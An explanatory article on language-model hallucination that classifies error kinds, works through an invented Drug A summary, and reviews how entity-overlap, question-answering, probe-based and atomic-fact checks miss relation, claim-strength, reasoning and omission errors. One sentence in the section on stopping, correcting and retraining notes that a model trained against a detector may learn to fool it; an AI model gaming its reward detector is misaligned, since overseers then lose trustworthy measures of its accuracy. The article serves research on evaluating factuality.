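# Hallucinations that entity-focused factuality checks miss

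## Kinds of factual error and one worked example

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its source or the available evidence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. Familiar examples are invented citations and wrong dates, and many automatic tests check for errors like these because names and numbers are easy to look up. But a text in which every name and number is correct can still give its reader a false belief.

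*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A company reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. A model writes in its summary that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. The company and the figure are correct, but the verb "exceeded" is wrong.

### True of the world, faithful to a source

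Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what one checks it against. Liu and colleagues trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Chatbots often answer without a source document, and for them the word came to cover false statements about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the two senses separate names. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, from the text the user supplied, or from the rest of the model's own answer.

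A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but contradicts the document. Answering "Cape Town" would be faithful to the document but false.

Bang and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data, and to treat factuality as a separate problem. On their account, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, rather than hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. They separate the two problems because the remedies differ. For example, a model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less but know no more than before. *How Do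 Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same division. The division suits developers who want to know which part of a system to fix. But a reader who relies on the answer gets the wrong city either way, so the broader definition, which includes factual errors, is better for judging whether a text misleads.

Liu and colleagues try to settle the dispute by making its hidden assumptions explicit. An evaluator has to state a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real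 address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

Definitions still differ on whether a claim with the value "unknown" is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues say it is not. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, count statements that nobody can verify as hallucinations, and the definition at the start of this section also includes them. This matters because many misleading sentences go beyond their source without contradicting it.

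### The kinds of error

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) illustrates its categories with a short passage about vaccines. In the passage, the FDA (the US drug regulator) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce it, scientists sequenced the virus's DNA, then identified possible vaccines, and then ran successful trials. The passage also describes a COVID-19 vaccine as unlikely to be ready that year, although trials have begun. The table's examples of entity, relation and discourse link errors are adapted from the paper, and its other examples are new sentences about the same passage.

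| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity error | A name, date, place, citation or number is wrong or invented | "The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019." |
| Relation error | The text states a false connection between real people, things or events | "The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019." |
| Discourse link error | The text connects two statements wrongly, for instance by reversing the order of events | "Scientists ran successful trials, then sequenced the virus's DNA." |
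| Claim-strength error | A claim is stronger than the evidence allows, as to cause, scope or certainty | "A COVID-19 vaccine will not be ready this year." |
| Omission | A fact or recommendation that the reader needed is missing | "A COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year," with no word of the trials under way |
| Invalid step | A conclusion does not follow from what came before, even if every premise is true | "The Ebola vaccine came five years after the outbreak, so the COVID-19 vaccine will too." |

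Entity errors and relation errors are easiest to tell apart by what would correct the sentence. Mishra and colleagues define an entity error as one where changing a single entity makes the whole sentence correct; in a relation error, the faulty part is a verb, preposition or adjective. Huang and colleagues give an example of each. A model's claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone is an entity error, because replacing his name with "Alexander Graham Bell" corrects it. When a model credits Edison with inventing the light bulb, both entities are right, but "invented" is wrong because he improved on existing designs.

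Swapped roles are a borderline case between entity and relation errors. If a text says the footballer Lionel Messi acquired the club Paris Saint-Germain, both names belong in the sentence and only the direction is wrong. Mishra and colleagues use this example for relation errors, whereas Pagnoni and colleagues classify such swaps as entity errors. "Relation error" is the more natural label because no name needs replacing.

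A relation error can occur within a single statement, but a discourse link error requires two, each of which may be true. In the example, scientists did run trials and did sequence the virus, but the word "then" puts these events in the wrong order.

Claim-strength errors usually overstate something real. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that credits the building of the Eiffel Tower with starting the global green architecture movement. The tower and the movement both exist, but the model exaggerates the tower's influence on the movement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies exaggerated and overgeneralized statements as "factual fabrication", along with things a model has made up entirely. That category is a poor fit for a sentence whose only fault may be a missing "probably". Liu and colleagues insist that an evaluator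 treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and many claim-strength errors come from losing that distinction.

Omission differs from the other kinds of error, which are errors in what the text says (errors of commission). An omission is not a statement, so strictly speaking it is not a hallucination, though it can mislead just as badly. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) still lists "information omission" as a type of hallucination, but only where the task calls for a complete and accurate account of the supplied text. This restriction is sensible because every summary leaves things out, and a gap is an error only when the reader needs the missing fact.

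*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes whether a step is grounded in the given information from whether it is valid, meaning that it follows from earlier steps. If the supplied text gives 1955 as the year Albert Einstein died, the statement that he died in 1965 is ungrounded. If the model has just written that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement is also invalid, because those premises lead to 1955. Researchers disagree on whether bad reasoning counts as factual error. Mishra and colleagues leave logical errors out of their scheme, while Huang and colleagues include them as a form of unfaithfulness. In *AutoData* (2026), the instructions for a model that labels errors in documents put wrong dates, numbers, names, events and attributions in one list and invalid reasoning from correct facts in another. Looking up the conclusion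 does not show whether the reasoning was valid, because a final answer can be correct even when a step leading to it was wrong (*Measuring AI Reasoning*, 2026).

### Precision, recall, false alarms and AUC

"Precision" and "recall" each name two measures that are easy to confuse, one for scoring a text and one for scoring a detector. A detector here is any program or person that tries to pick out flawed texts.

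For a text, factual precision is the share of its stated facts that are supported:

factual precision = supported facts in the text ÷ all facts in the text

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, count in atomic facts, which are short statements carrying one piece of information each. They ask whether a chosen source supports each fact, and not whether it is true in some absolute sense. Factual recall looks for what is missing:

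factual recall = needed facts that the text contains ÷ all facts that it should contain

A one-line summary of the vaccine passage, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019," has a factual precision of 100%. If the reader needed five facts from the passage and this line supplies one, its factual recall is 20%. A summary can therefore score well on precision alone by saying little, as Min and colleagues acknowledge.

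Recall is harder to measure, because somebody first has to decide what the text should contain. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) compile a list of expected facts from retrieved documents and have a model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They can then give important facts more weight, so that leaving out a warning lowers the score more than leaving out a minor date.

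A detector's recall is the share of flawed items it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. A page in Google's machine learning course explains all three with a spam filter, where recall is the share of spam the filter catches and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate mail it blocks.

A detector's precision falls as errors become rarer, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are flawed, and a detector flags 80 of those along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, but only 80 of its 170 flags are correct, so its precision is 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were flawed, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would flag 8 flawed answers and 99 sound ones, and its precision would be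 about 7%.

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold the user picks. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUC, short for "area under the curve", evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random flawed item scores higher than a random sound one. Say two flawed answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The flawed answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a flawed and a sound answer, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Google's *Classification*, a page of the same course, recommends AUC for comparing models when flawed and sound items are roughly balanced in number. When errors are rare, a detector can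 have a good AUC and still have the kind of poor precision just described.

### The Drug A example

The following case is invented. A model has this source:

> An observational study funded by Maker B followed 400 adults over 65 for a year. Falls occurred in 12% of those taking Drug A and 18% of those not taking it. Among people with kidney disease, Drug A users bled more often.

It writes this answer:

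> A study run by Maker B followed 400 adults over 65 for a year. Drug A prevented falls (12% against 18%). It is therefore safe for all older adults.

The example contains five errors, but a checker who compares only names and numbers will find none of them. Maker B, Drug A, the 400 participants, the age limit of 65 and the length of one year all appear in the source, and the two percentages are right and in the right order.

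| In the answer | In the source | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "run by" | "funded by" | Relation error |
| "prevented" | Falls were less common among users | Claim-strength error (cause) |
| "all older adults" | 400 adults over 65 | Claim-strength error (scope) |
| "therefore safe" | A difference in falls, which does not establish safety | Invalid step |
| Nothing | More bleeding among users with kidney disease | Omission |

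The source supports only the claim that Maker B paid for the study. "Run by" does not contradict this, because Maker B might also have carried out the study. Under the three-way scheme of Liu and colleagues, the claim would be classified as unknown if the source were treated as the whole reference world. The difference still matters because a reader may trust a study less if the manufacturer collected and analysed the data itself.

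The word "prevented" is unsupported because the study was observational. The researchers did not decide who took Drug A, and doctors may have prescribed it mostly to sturdier patients, who would have fallen less often anyway. The figures of 12% and 18% could have arisen even if the drug had no effect on falls.

"All older adults" is an error in the quantifier, the part of a sentence that specifies how many cases it covers. Results from 400 people over one year cannot support a claim about everyone over 65, especially when the source identifies a group that fared worse.

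The step "therefore safe" is invalid even if everything before it in the answer is true, because a drug can prevent falls and still damage the liver. The step would be just as invalid if Drug A later turned out to be safe.

The answer doesn't mention the bleeding risk, so a checker who goes through it statement by statement will miss the omission. To find it, someone has to start from the source and ask what an older patient would need to know. A sound answer might be: "An observational study funded by Maker B followed 400 adults over 65 for a year. Drug A users fell less often (12% against 18%), but the drug may not be the reason. Among people with kidney disease, users bled more often."

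These kinds of error overlap. "Prevented" overstates the evidence and misdescribes the relation between a drug and an outcome. "Therefore" marks a faulty inference, but an annotator following Pagnoni and colleagues' scheme could label it a discourse link error, their category for wrong connecting words between statements. Their scheme also allows several labels for one sentence, and Lee and Hockenmaier note that a single reasoning step can fail more than one test. The last sentence of the Drug A answer contains both an invalid step and a false quantifier, and the omission of the bleeding risk makes each harder to notice. Correcting only the quantifier would leave the invalid step in place, because "It is therefore safe for older adults without kidney disease" covers fewer people but still does not follow from the figures on falls.

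## Checks that look for wrong names, dates and numbers

Researchers check for wrong names, dates and numbers in four main ways. They count how many of an answer's names appear in its source, ask questions whose answers are names, read a model's internal state as it writes a name, or count how often two names occur together in training data. The Drug A answer is a useful test for each method because none of its errors are in its names or numbers.

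The focus on names made sense at first. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2019 paper on checking summaries, found that most errors by summarizers at the time were wrong entity names, numbers and pronouns, while errors of negation and common sense were rarer. Those summarizers were far weaker than current models, so this mix of errors is out of date.

### Entity overlap

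The simplest check starts with a named-entity recognizer, a program that marks people, organizations, places, dates and quantities in a text. A second program then looks for each marked item in the source:

entity overlap = entities in the answer that occur in the source ÷ all entities in the answer

All seven entities in the Drug A answer occur in the source, so its overlap is 7 ÷ 7 = 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the model had swapped the two percentages and reported that people taking the drug fell more often. Overlap doesn't depend on where an entity appears in the sentence, so it misses even a wrong number if that number occurs somewhere in the source.

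*Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) measures entity hallucination with "precision-source", the share of a summary's entities that also appear in the source article. One of its summarizers scored 62%, so 38% of the entities in its summaries had no match in the article. Some of those may have been harmless, since a summary can abbreviate a name or add a true one. The same summarizer repeated only 6% of the article's entities. Such a low figure is normal for a summary, so it can't be used to detect that a decisive fact is missing.

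A developer can also build a summarizer around the measure. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) separates inconsistencies in entities from inconsistencies in relations and addresses only those in entities. In its example, a summary mentions Hampshire, an English county that doesn't appear in the news article. The paper's summarizer copies entities from the source, which made the entities more consistent and left coverage of the important content essentially unchanged. However, a summary that copies a name correctly can still use the wrong verb with it.

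### Questions whose answers are names

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed a metric called QAGS that takes more of the sentence into account. It works in four steps:

1. A program extracts named entities and noun phrases from the summary as candidate answers.
2. A question-writing model turns them into questions, of which the metric keeps the 20 most probable after filtering.
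3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The metric compares the two answers by the words they share and averages the result over all questions.

In the paper's example, a summary of an article about a rugby match says Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but the article says Joel Moon did. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore gets different answers from the two texts. The summary also says Ryan Hall was "sent to Leeds Rhino" for the first time, but in the article he was sent to the sin-bin. When asked who was sent to Leeds Rhino, the question-answering model finds no answer in the article. Entity overlap would have missed both errors, because Sinfield, Hall and Leeds all appear in the article.

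QAGS can thus catch some relation errors, since each question includes a relation, but its reliability depends on whether the question-answering model detects questions with a false premise. For the Drug A answer, one question might be "What did Drug A prevent?" A model that has to pick a phrase from the source will probably pick "falls", and the two answers will match, because the overstated verb is in the question and the metric compares only answers. The omitted bleeding risk cannot lower the score either, because every question comes from the summary. Wang and colleagues' formula gives full marks to any summary that contains a subset of the source's information.

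On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the next best metric, which counts shared words. On XSum, a dataset of single-sentence summaries that paraphrase more freely, the correlation was only 0.17. Stronger question-answering models did not help. Of the three that Wang and colleagues tried, the strongest gave the lowest correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, classes QAGS and a similar metric, FEQA, as entity-level checks. It describes them as easier to interpret than metrics that compare whole sentences, but says they take a lot of computation.

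### Uncertainty about single words

Overlap and question-answering checks both need a source text. A chatbot that answers from memory has none, so a detector has to search for evidence or use signals from the model. One such signal is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested uncertainty scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They took atomic facts that people had already labelled true or false and traced each label back to the words responsible. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for instance, the date is right but the place is wrong. The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, has 18,785 labelled units, 15% of them hallucinated. It counts any meaningful unit as an entity, including phrases such as "strategic thinking".

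That broad definition makes it possible to estimate what a check of names alone would skip. Words outside named entities made up 73.8% of the text, and 18.2% of them were hallucinated. Named entities had nearly double that rate. Out of every 100 words, then, about 13 were hallucinated words outside names and about 9 were hallucinated words in names. Names are riskier word for word, but more than half of the hallucinated words in these biographies were somewhere else. (Some of those will belong to a phrase that also contains a wrong name, and the biographies come from an old model.)

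The five uncertainty scores that Yeh and colleagues computed with the model Llama 3 8B did poorly. Three had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The best, called Focus, reached 0.78 by concentrating on keywords and carrying uncertainty forward from earlier words. Even at its most favourable threshold, only 38% of its flags were correct, and it caught 66% of the hallucinated units. A model can be unsure which name to write next because many would fit, and Focus often flagged names that were right, such as the film title "A Bronx Tale".

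By checking relations as well as names, *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) beat the strongest earlier detector on HalluEntity by 15.3 points on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. It breaks each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, adding one detail at a time, and compares each triple with a reference text. For example, "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China" is split into three claims: enoki is a mushroom, it is cultivated in China, and it is cultivated in northern China. If the reference supports only the first two, the program marks "northern" as unsupported. A false verb can also make a triple fail, but the program then marks the verb's object as the error.

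### Probes that read the model's internal state

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors that run while the model is still writing. They needed many long answers with every wrong entity marked. To collect the answers, they asked several models thousands of questions on medicine, law, history and other subjects, and requested as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible.

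Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then extracted the entities from each answer word for word, searched for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. They instructed Claude that an entity must be correct in its sentence as well as real, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery should fail.

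The labels are decent but noisy, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. In a second test, the researchers inserted 904 known errors into 100 passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unaltered text. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to find than these inserted ones, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

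The detector itself is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally for each token. For token *i* with hidden state **h**ᵢ, the probe outputs a probability that the token is part of a hallucinated entity:

pᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The hidden state comes from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity usually covers several tokens, and its score is the highest among them:

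score of an entity = maximum of pᵢ over its tokens

The check uses the maximum token score because often only one token in an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits, and averaging the scores would dilute it. For the same reason, training counts every token in a labelled entity at first, but later counts only the highest-scoring one.

The researchers also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which adds small trainable adapters to the model's own layers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

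| Test set | Best uncertainty score (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) | LoRA probe (AUC) | LoRA probe's recall at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

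The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH. Asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked much worse on long answers, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

A recall of about 70% at 10% false alarms is modest. If 15 of 100 entities in an answer were wrong, as in HalluEntity, the LoRA probe would catch about 11 of them and also flag 8 or 9 correct ones. The recall and false-alarm rates for long answers cover only the entities that Claude had marked. False statements with no marked entity are left out of the recall calculation, so the share of all false statements caught could be much lower than 70%.

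Solutions to MATH problems have no entities to score, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the highest score among its tokens and tested how well that score predicted whether the final answer was right. The AUC of 0.88 suggests that the probe picks up some general sign that the model is going wrong, but it does not show that the probe can locate an invalid step. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where an uncertainty score based on sampling ten solutions (0.852) slightly beat the linear probe (0.845).

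### Why check entities at all?

Obeso and colleagues chose entities mainly for practical reasons. An entity has a clear first and last token, so a label can be attached to exact positions in the text. A whole claim often isn't complete until the end of the sentence, and a checker has to rewrite it before looking it up, which breaks the link to the original tokens. Checking claims also takes far more computation, since one sentence can contain dozens of them, each requiring several searches and calls to another model. A linear probe adds almost no computation to what the model is already doing, and only a method with so little overhead can check an answer as it is being written.

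Their other argument is that focusing on entities loses little, because false claims typically contain a fabricated or misused entity. They don't test this, and much depends on what counts as "misused". If a text says that Edison invented the telephone, a checker can treat "Edison" as a misused entity and flag it. But if a text wrongly says that Drug A prevented falls, there is no wrong entity to flag, because the text names the right drug and the right outcome.

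The researchers acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that many factual errors assert false relationships between real entities, which leaves no single hallucinated entity to detect. Their labels support this. The median labelled span was 5 tokens long and 90% had no more than about 13, but a few were much longer, and on inspection these often marked relation errors. An example is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", where the Senate and the senator are both real and the doubt is about what happened between them. Claude had been instructed to extract only the entity itself, but apparently did not follow that instruction when no single entity captured the error.

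So the probes' training data included some relation errors, and the probes may catch some in use. How many is unknown, because Obeso and colleagues report no separate results for relation errors. They describe the long spans as a minority of cases, which could mean that relation errors are rare in these answers or that a labeller told to look for entities usually misses them.

### Pairs of names in the training data

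*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) decides when a model should stop and retrieve documents (retrieval-augmented generation). It bases this decision on what the model could have learned from its training text, rather than on the model's internal state. It uses an index of about 4 trillion tokens of training text, which can count how often any phrase appears within milliseconds.

The first check comes before the model starts writing. If the entities in the question occur fewer than 1,000 times on average in the training text, the system retrieves documents straight away, since the model probably knows little about them. The second check runs after each sentence. A small model extracts triples of a head entity *h*, a relation *r* and a tail entity *t*, and the system counts how often the two entities occur near each other:

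cooc(h, t) = number of passages in the training text that contain both h and t

If any pair in the sentence never occurs together in a passage (a window of 1,000 tokens), the system searches for the head entity together with the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence. In one example, the model is asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski but gives his mother as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occur together, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrects the mother's name to Małgorzata Braunek.

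On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, OLMo 2 13B got 41.7% of answers exactly right with this method, compared with 29.7% with the best competing method. GPT-5-chat improved from 51.0% to 59.7%, even though its training data is secret and the researchers had to use OLMo 2's instead.

The count leaves out the relation between the names because the same relation can be worded in many ways ("employed by", "worked at"), while names vary less. Variation in names can still cause an unnecessary search, since "NYC" may fail to match a passage about "New York City". The count gives good evidence of an error when two names never occur together. Its more serious weakness is that it can miss an error when they do, because the names may be connected in some way other than the one stated.

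Min, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters using 200 wrong answers by OLMo 2 7B from each of two question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They had the model GPT-5.2 Thinking mark the hallucinated sentences, then checked which of these the pair count had flagged.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Flagged by the pair count | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
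| Missed | 88 (48%) | 107 (53%) |
| Wrong relations among those missed | 60 (68%) | 63 (59%) |
| Flagged after adding a relation check | 149 (81%) | 156 (77%) |

In both sets, nearly a third of all the hallucinated sentences stated wrong relations that the check missed. This is the most direct evidence so far of how much a check on names misses, but the hallucinations came from a small model answering questions about films, people and places, and another model supplied the labels.

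When two entities do occur together, the relation check in the last row searches the training text for the exact phrase formed by head, relation and tail, and the system retrieves documents if the phrase never appears. This caught 54 previously missed sentences in HotpotQA and 61 in 2WikiMultihopQA, and raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points. It also increased retrievals by 39% and 51%. The analysis covers only hallucinated sentences, so it gives no false-alarm rate. That rate may be high, because many true statements never appear in training text in exactly those words.

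Neither version catches invalid reasoning steps. The researchers trained the extractor to return nothing for conclusions such as "Thus, Kumbasaram came out first" (Kumbasaram is a film), reasoning that these add no new facts to verify. "It is therefore safe for all older adults" would go unchecked for the same reason.

### Stopping, correcting and retraining

A detector that runs while the model is writing can also intervene. Obeso and colleagues tested a blunt version of this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the model and replied that it didn't know. With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

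For every 1,000 questions, that means wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct ones fell by more than half, from about 212 to 96. Qwen 2.5 7B lost an even larger share of its correct answers, which fell from about 44 per 1,000 to 13. The trade might be worth making when a wrong answer would do serious harm, as with a drug dose, but Obeso and colleagues consider it impractical for ordinary use. SimpleQA also suits an entity probe, since a short factual answer leaves little room for errors other than a wrong name or number.

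*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to correct a model and to train it. When a probe flags a passage written by Gemma 3 12B, the system prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Other probes then grade the withdrawal or correction, and their grades serve as the reward during training. This grading cost about $3,800 in computing over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for grading by a large model with web search.

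The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors unprompted. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have led the model to make fewer errors in the rest of the text. The probes caught 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were correct. The model fixed 22% of the errors they caught, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled the other 42%, so it directly resolved only about a third of all its hallucinations.

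Inserting corrections lost much less content than stopping did. Answers with inserted corrections contained 59.1 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 from the original model. Without the insertions, the trained model made almost exactly as many claims as before, so it had not simply learned to make fewer.

A model trained against a detector may learn to fool it. Prasad and colleagues reduced that risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not alter. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) similarly uses a frozen critic to train a group of cooperating models that answer from retrieved documents. The critic provides part of the reward, based on signals from the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on.

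Freezing the detector does not widen the range of errors it looks for. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract and check claims, both to produce the training labels and to measure the final result. They audited its judgments by hand, but the 58% covers only the kinds of error that Gemini's extraction picks up. If Gemini marked "Drug A" and "12%" but skipped "prevented", a model could earn the full reward without correcting the verb.

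## How atomic-fact scoring works

Atomic-fact scoring splits a long answer into short statements, checks each one against evidence and calculates the share that the evidence supports. It checks more than names because the statements include verbs. A verifier can reject "Drug A prevented falls" even though the drug and the falls are both real. But each step of the method misses different errors.

Three versions of atomic-fact scoring set the pattern for later work. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checked facts against Wikipedia and was tested on biographies. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) used web search instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) added a filter to remove statements that can't be checked. The approach is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

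### The basic design

Min and colleagues scored atomic facts rather than whole sentences because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. In biographies written by ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of sentences contained both kinds.

A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its answers:

FActScore = sum of the answers' factual precision ÷ number of prompts answered

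Refusals drop out of the average, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Min and colleagues say the method does not apply to nuanced or debatable claims, and may not suit human writing that contains implicit deception. An answer that misleads through emphasis and faulty connections raises much the same difficulty, whether a person or a model wrote it.

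In the original study, the model InstructGPT generated a list of facts for each biography and annotators corrected it. A second group then checked each fact against Wikipedia, at a total cost of about $4 per biography. The automatic version skips the corrections, retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a model whether each fact is true. Its average score was within two percentage points of the human one when the best verifier was used for each system under test.

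That figure can understate the errors in individual judgments, because wrongly accepted facts can cancel out wrongly rejected ones in an average. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller verifier based on Llama, yet its average was further from the human score for two of the three systems. Most of its mistakes were accepting facts that the source did not support.

### Splitting the text

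A language model splits the text into facts, guided by instructions and a few worked examples. The split can lose part of a sentence's meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the martial artist Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best in the world. A model can split this into two facts, that Norris won the championship and that he has that reputation. The evidence may support both, but neither includes the claim that the victory strengthened his reputation.

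The method's main limitation is that it checks relations within an atomic fact, but usually not relations between facts. In the Drug A answer, "prevented" links a drug to an outcome within one statement, so the verifier checks it. "Therefore" links two statements and is lost when they are split into separate items on a list. "Then" is lost in the same way, so a text can reverse the order of two real events and still get a perfect score. The false stories in MontageLie, a benchmark built around this gap, consist of true statements arranged misleadingly.

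A splitter can also drop conditions. If it turns "Drug A is safe unless the patient has kidney disease" into "Drug A is safe", the verifier checks a claim that isn't in the answer. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) compared lists of facts that people and seven language models extracted from German administrative documents. Even with detailed guidelines, the annotators disagreed about how finely to split a sentence and whether to repeat its conditions in each fact. The models, which were older ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, often merged separate facts, left out conditions or overgeneralized. Schmidt and colleagues blame the lack of an agreed definition of an atomic fact. It isn't clear, for example, how many facts "The dog was brown and very tall" contains.

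### Making each fact stand alone

A fact taken out of its paragraph may no longer make sense. For example, FActScore can produce the fact "His notable film credits include The Game" without identifying "his". This does little harm when the verifier checks every fact against the same person's Wikipedia page, but a web search would fail without the name. SAFE therefore has a model replace vague references in each fact with names, a step researchers call decontextualization.

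VeriScore splits and rewrites in one step. The model receives each sentence of the answer with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the user's question if there is one, so it can replace "the study" with the study's name as it writes the claim.

If the model adds too little when it rewrites a claim, the verifier may accept the claim based on evidence about someone else with the same name. If it adds too much, the verifier may reject a sound claim because of a detail that came from elsewhere. The model can even add details that do not appear in the answer at all. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports such additions in claims from VeriScore.

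### Filtering out what nobody can verify

FActScore and SAFE extract almost everything in an answer, including opinions and personal anecdotes. Song and colleagues collected examples from SAFE, including "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". A verifier will find no support for these statements, so they lower the answer's score even if it contains no factual error.

SAFE tries to remove unsuitable facts with a relevance check, in which a model decides whether each fact is worth verifying. When Song and colleagues applied SAFE to five texts, the check removed 11% of the 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In one case, a user asked about beautifully decorated castles, and the check discarded the construction dates of a castle the answer recommended, so SAFE would have missed any error in those dates.

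VeriScore instead filters claims as it extracts them. It keeps claims that describe a single event or state, along with any details of time, place or circumstance needed to identify it, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books, but only 0.03 from short stories.

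Excluding advice makes sense for a measure of factuality, but it can leave the beliefs behind that advice unchecked. The filter should keep "Drug A is safe for all older adults" because it is a claim about the world. It would probably drop "All older adults should take Drug A", although that sentence depends on the same unsupported belief and a patient is more likely to act on it.

### Finding evidence and judging each fact

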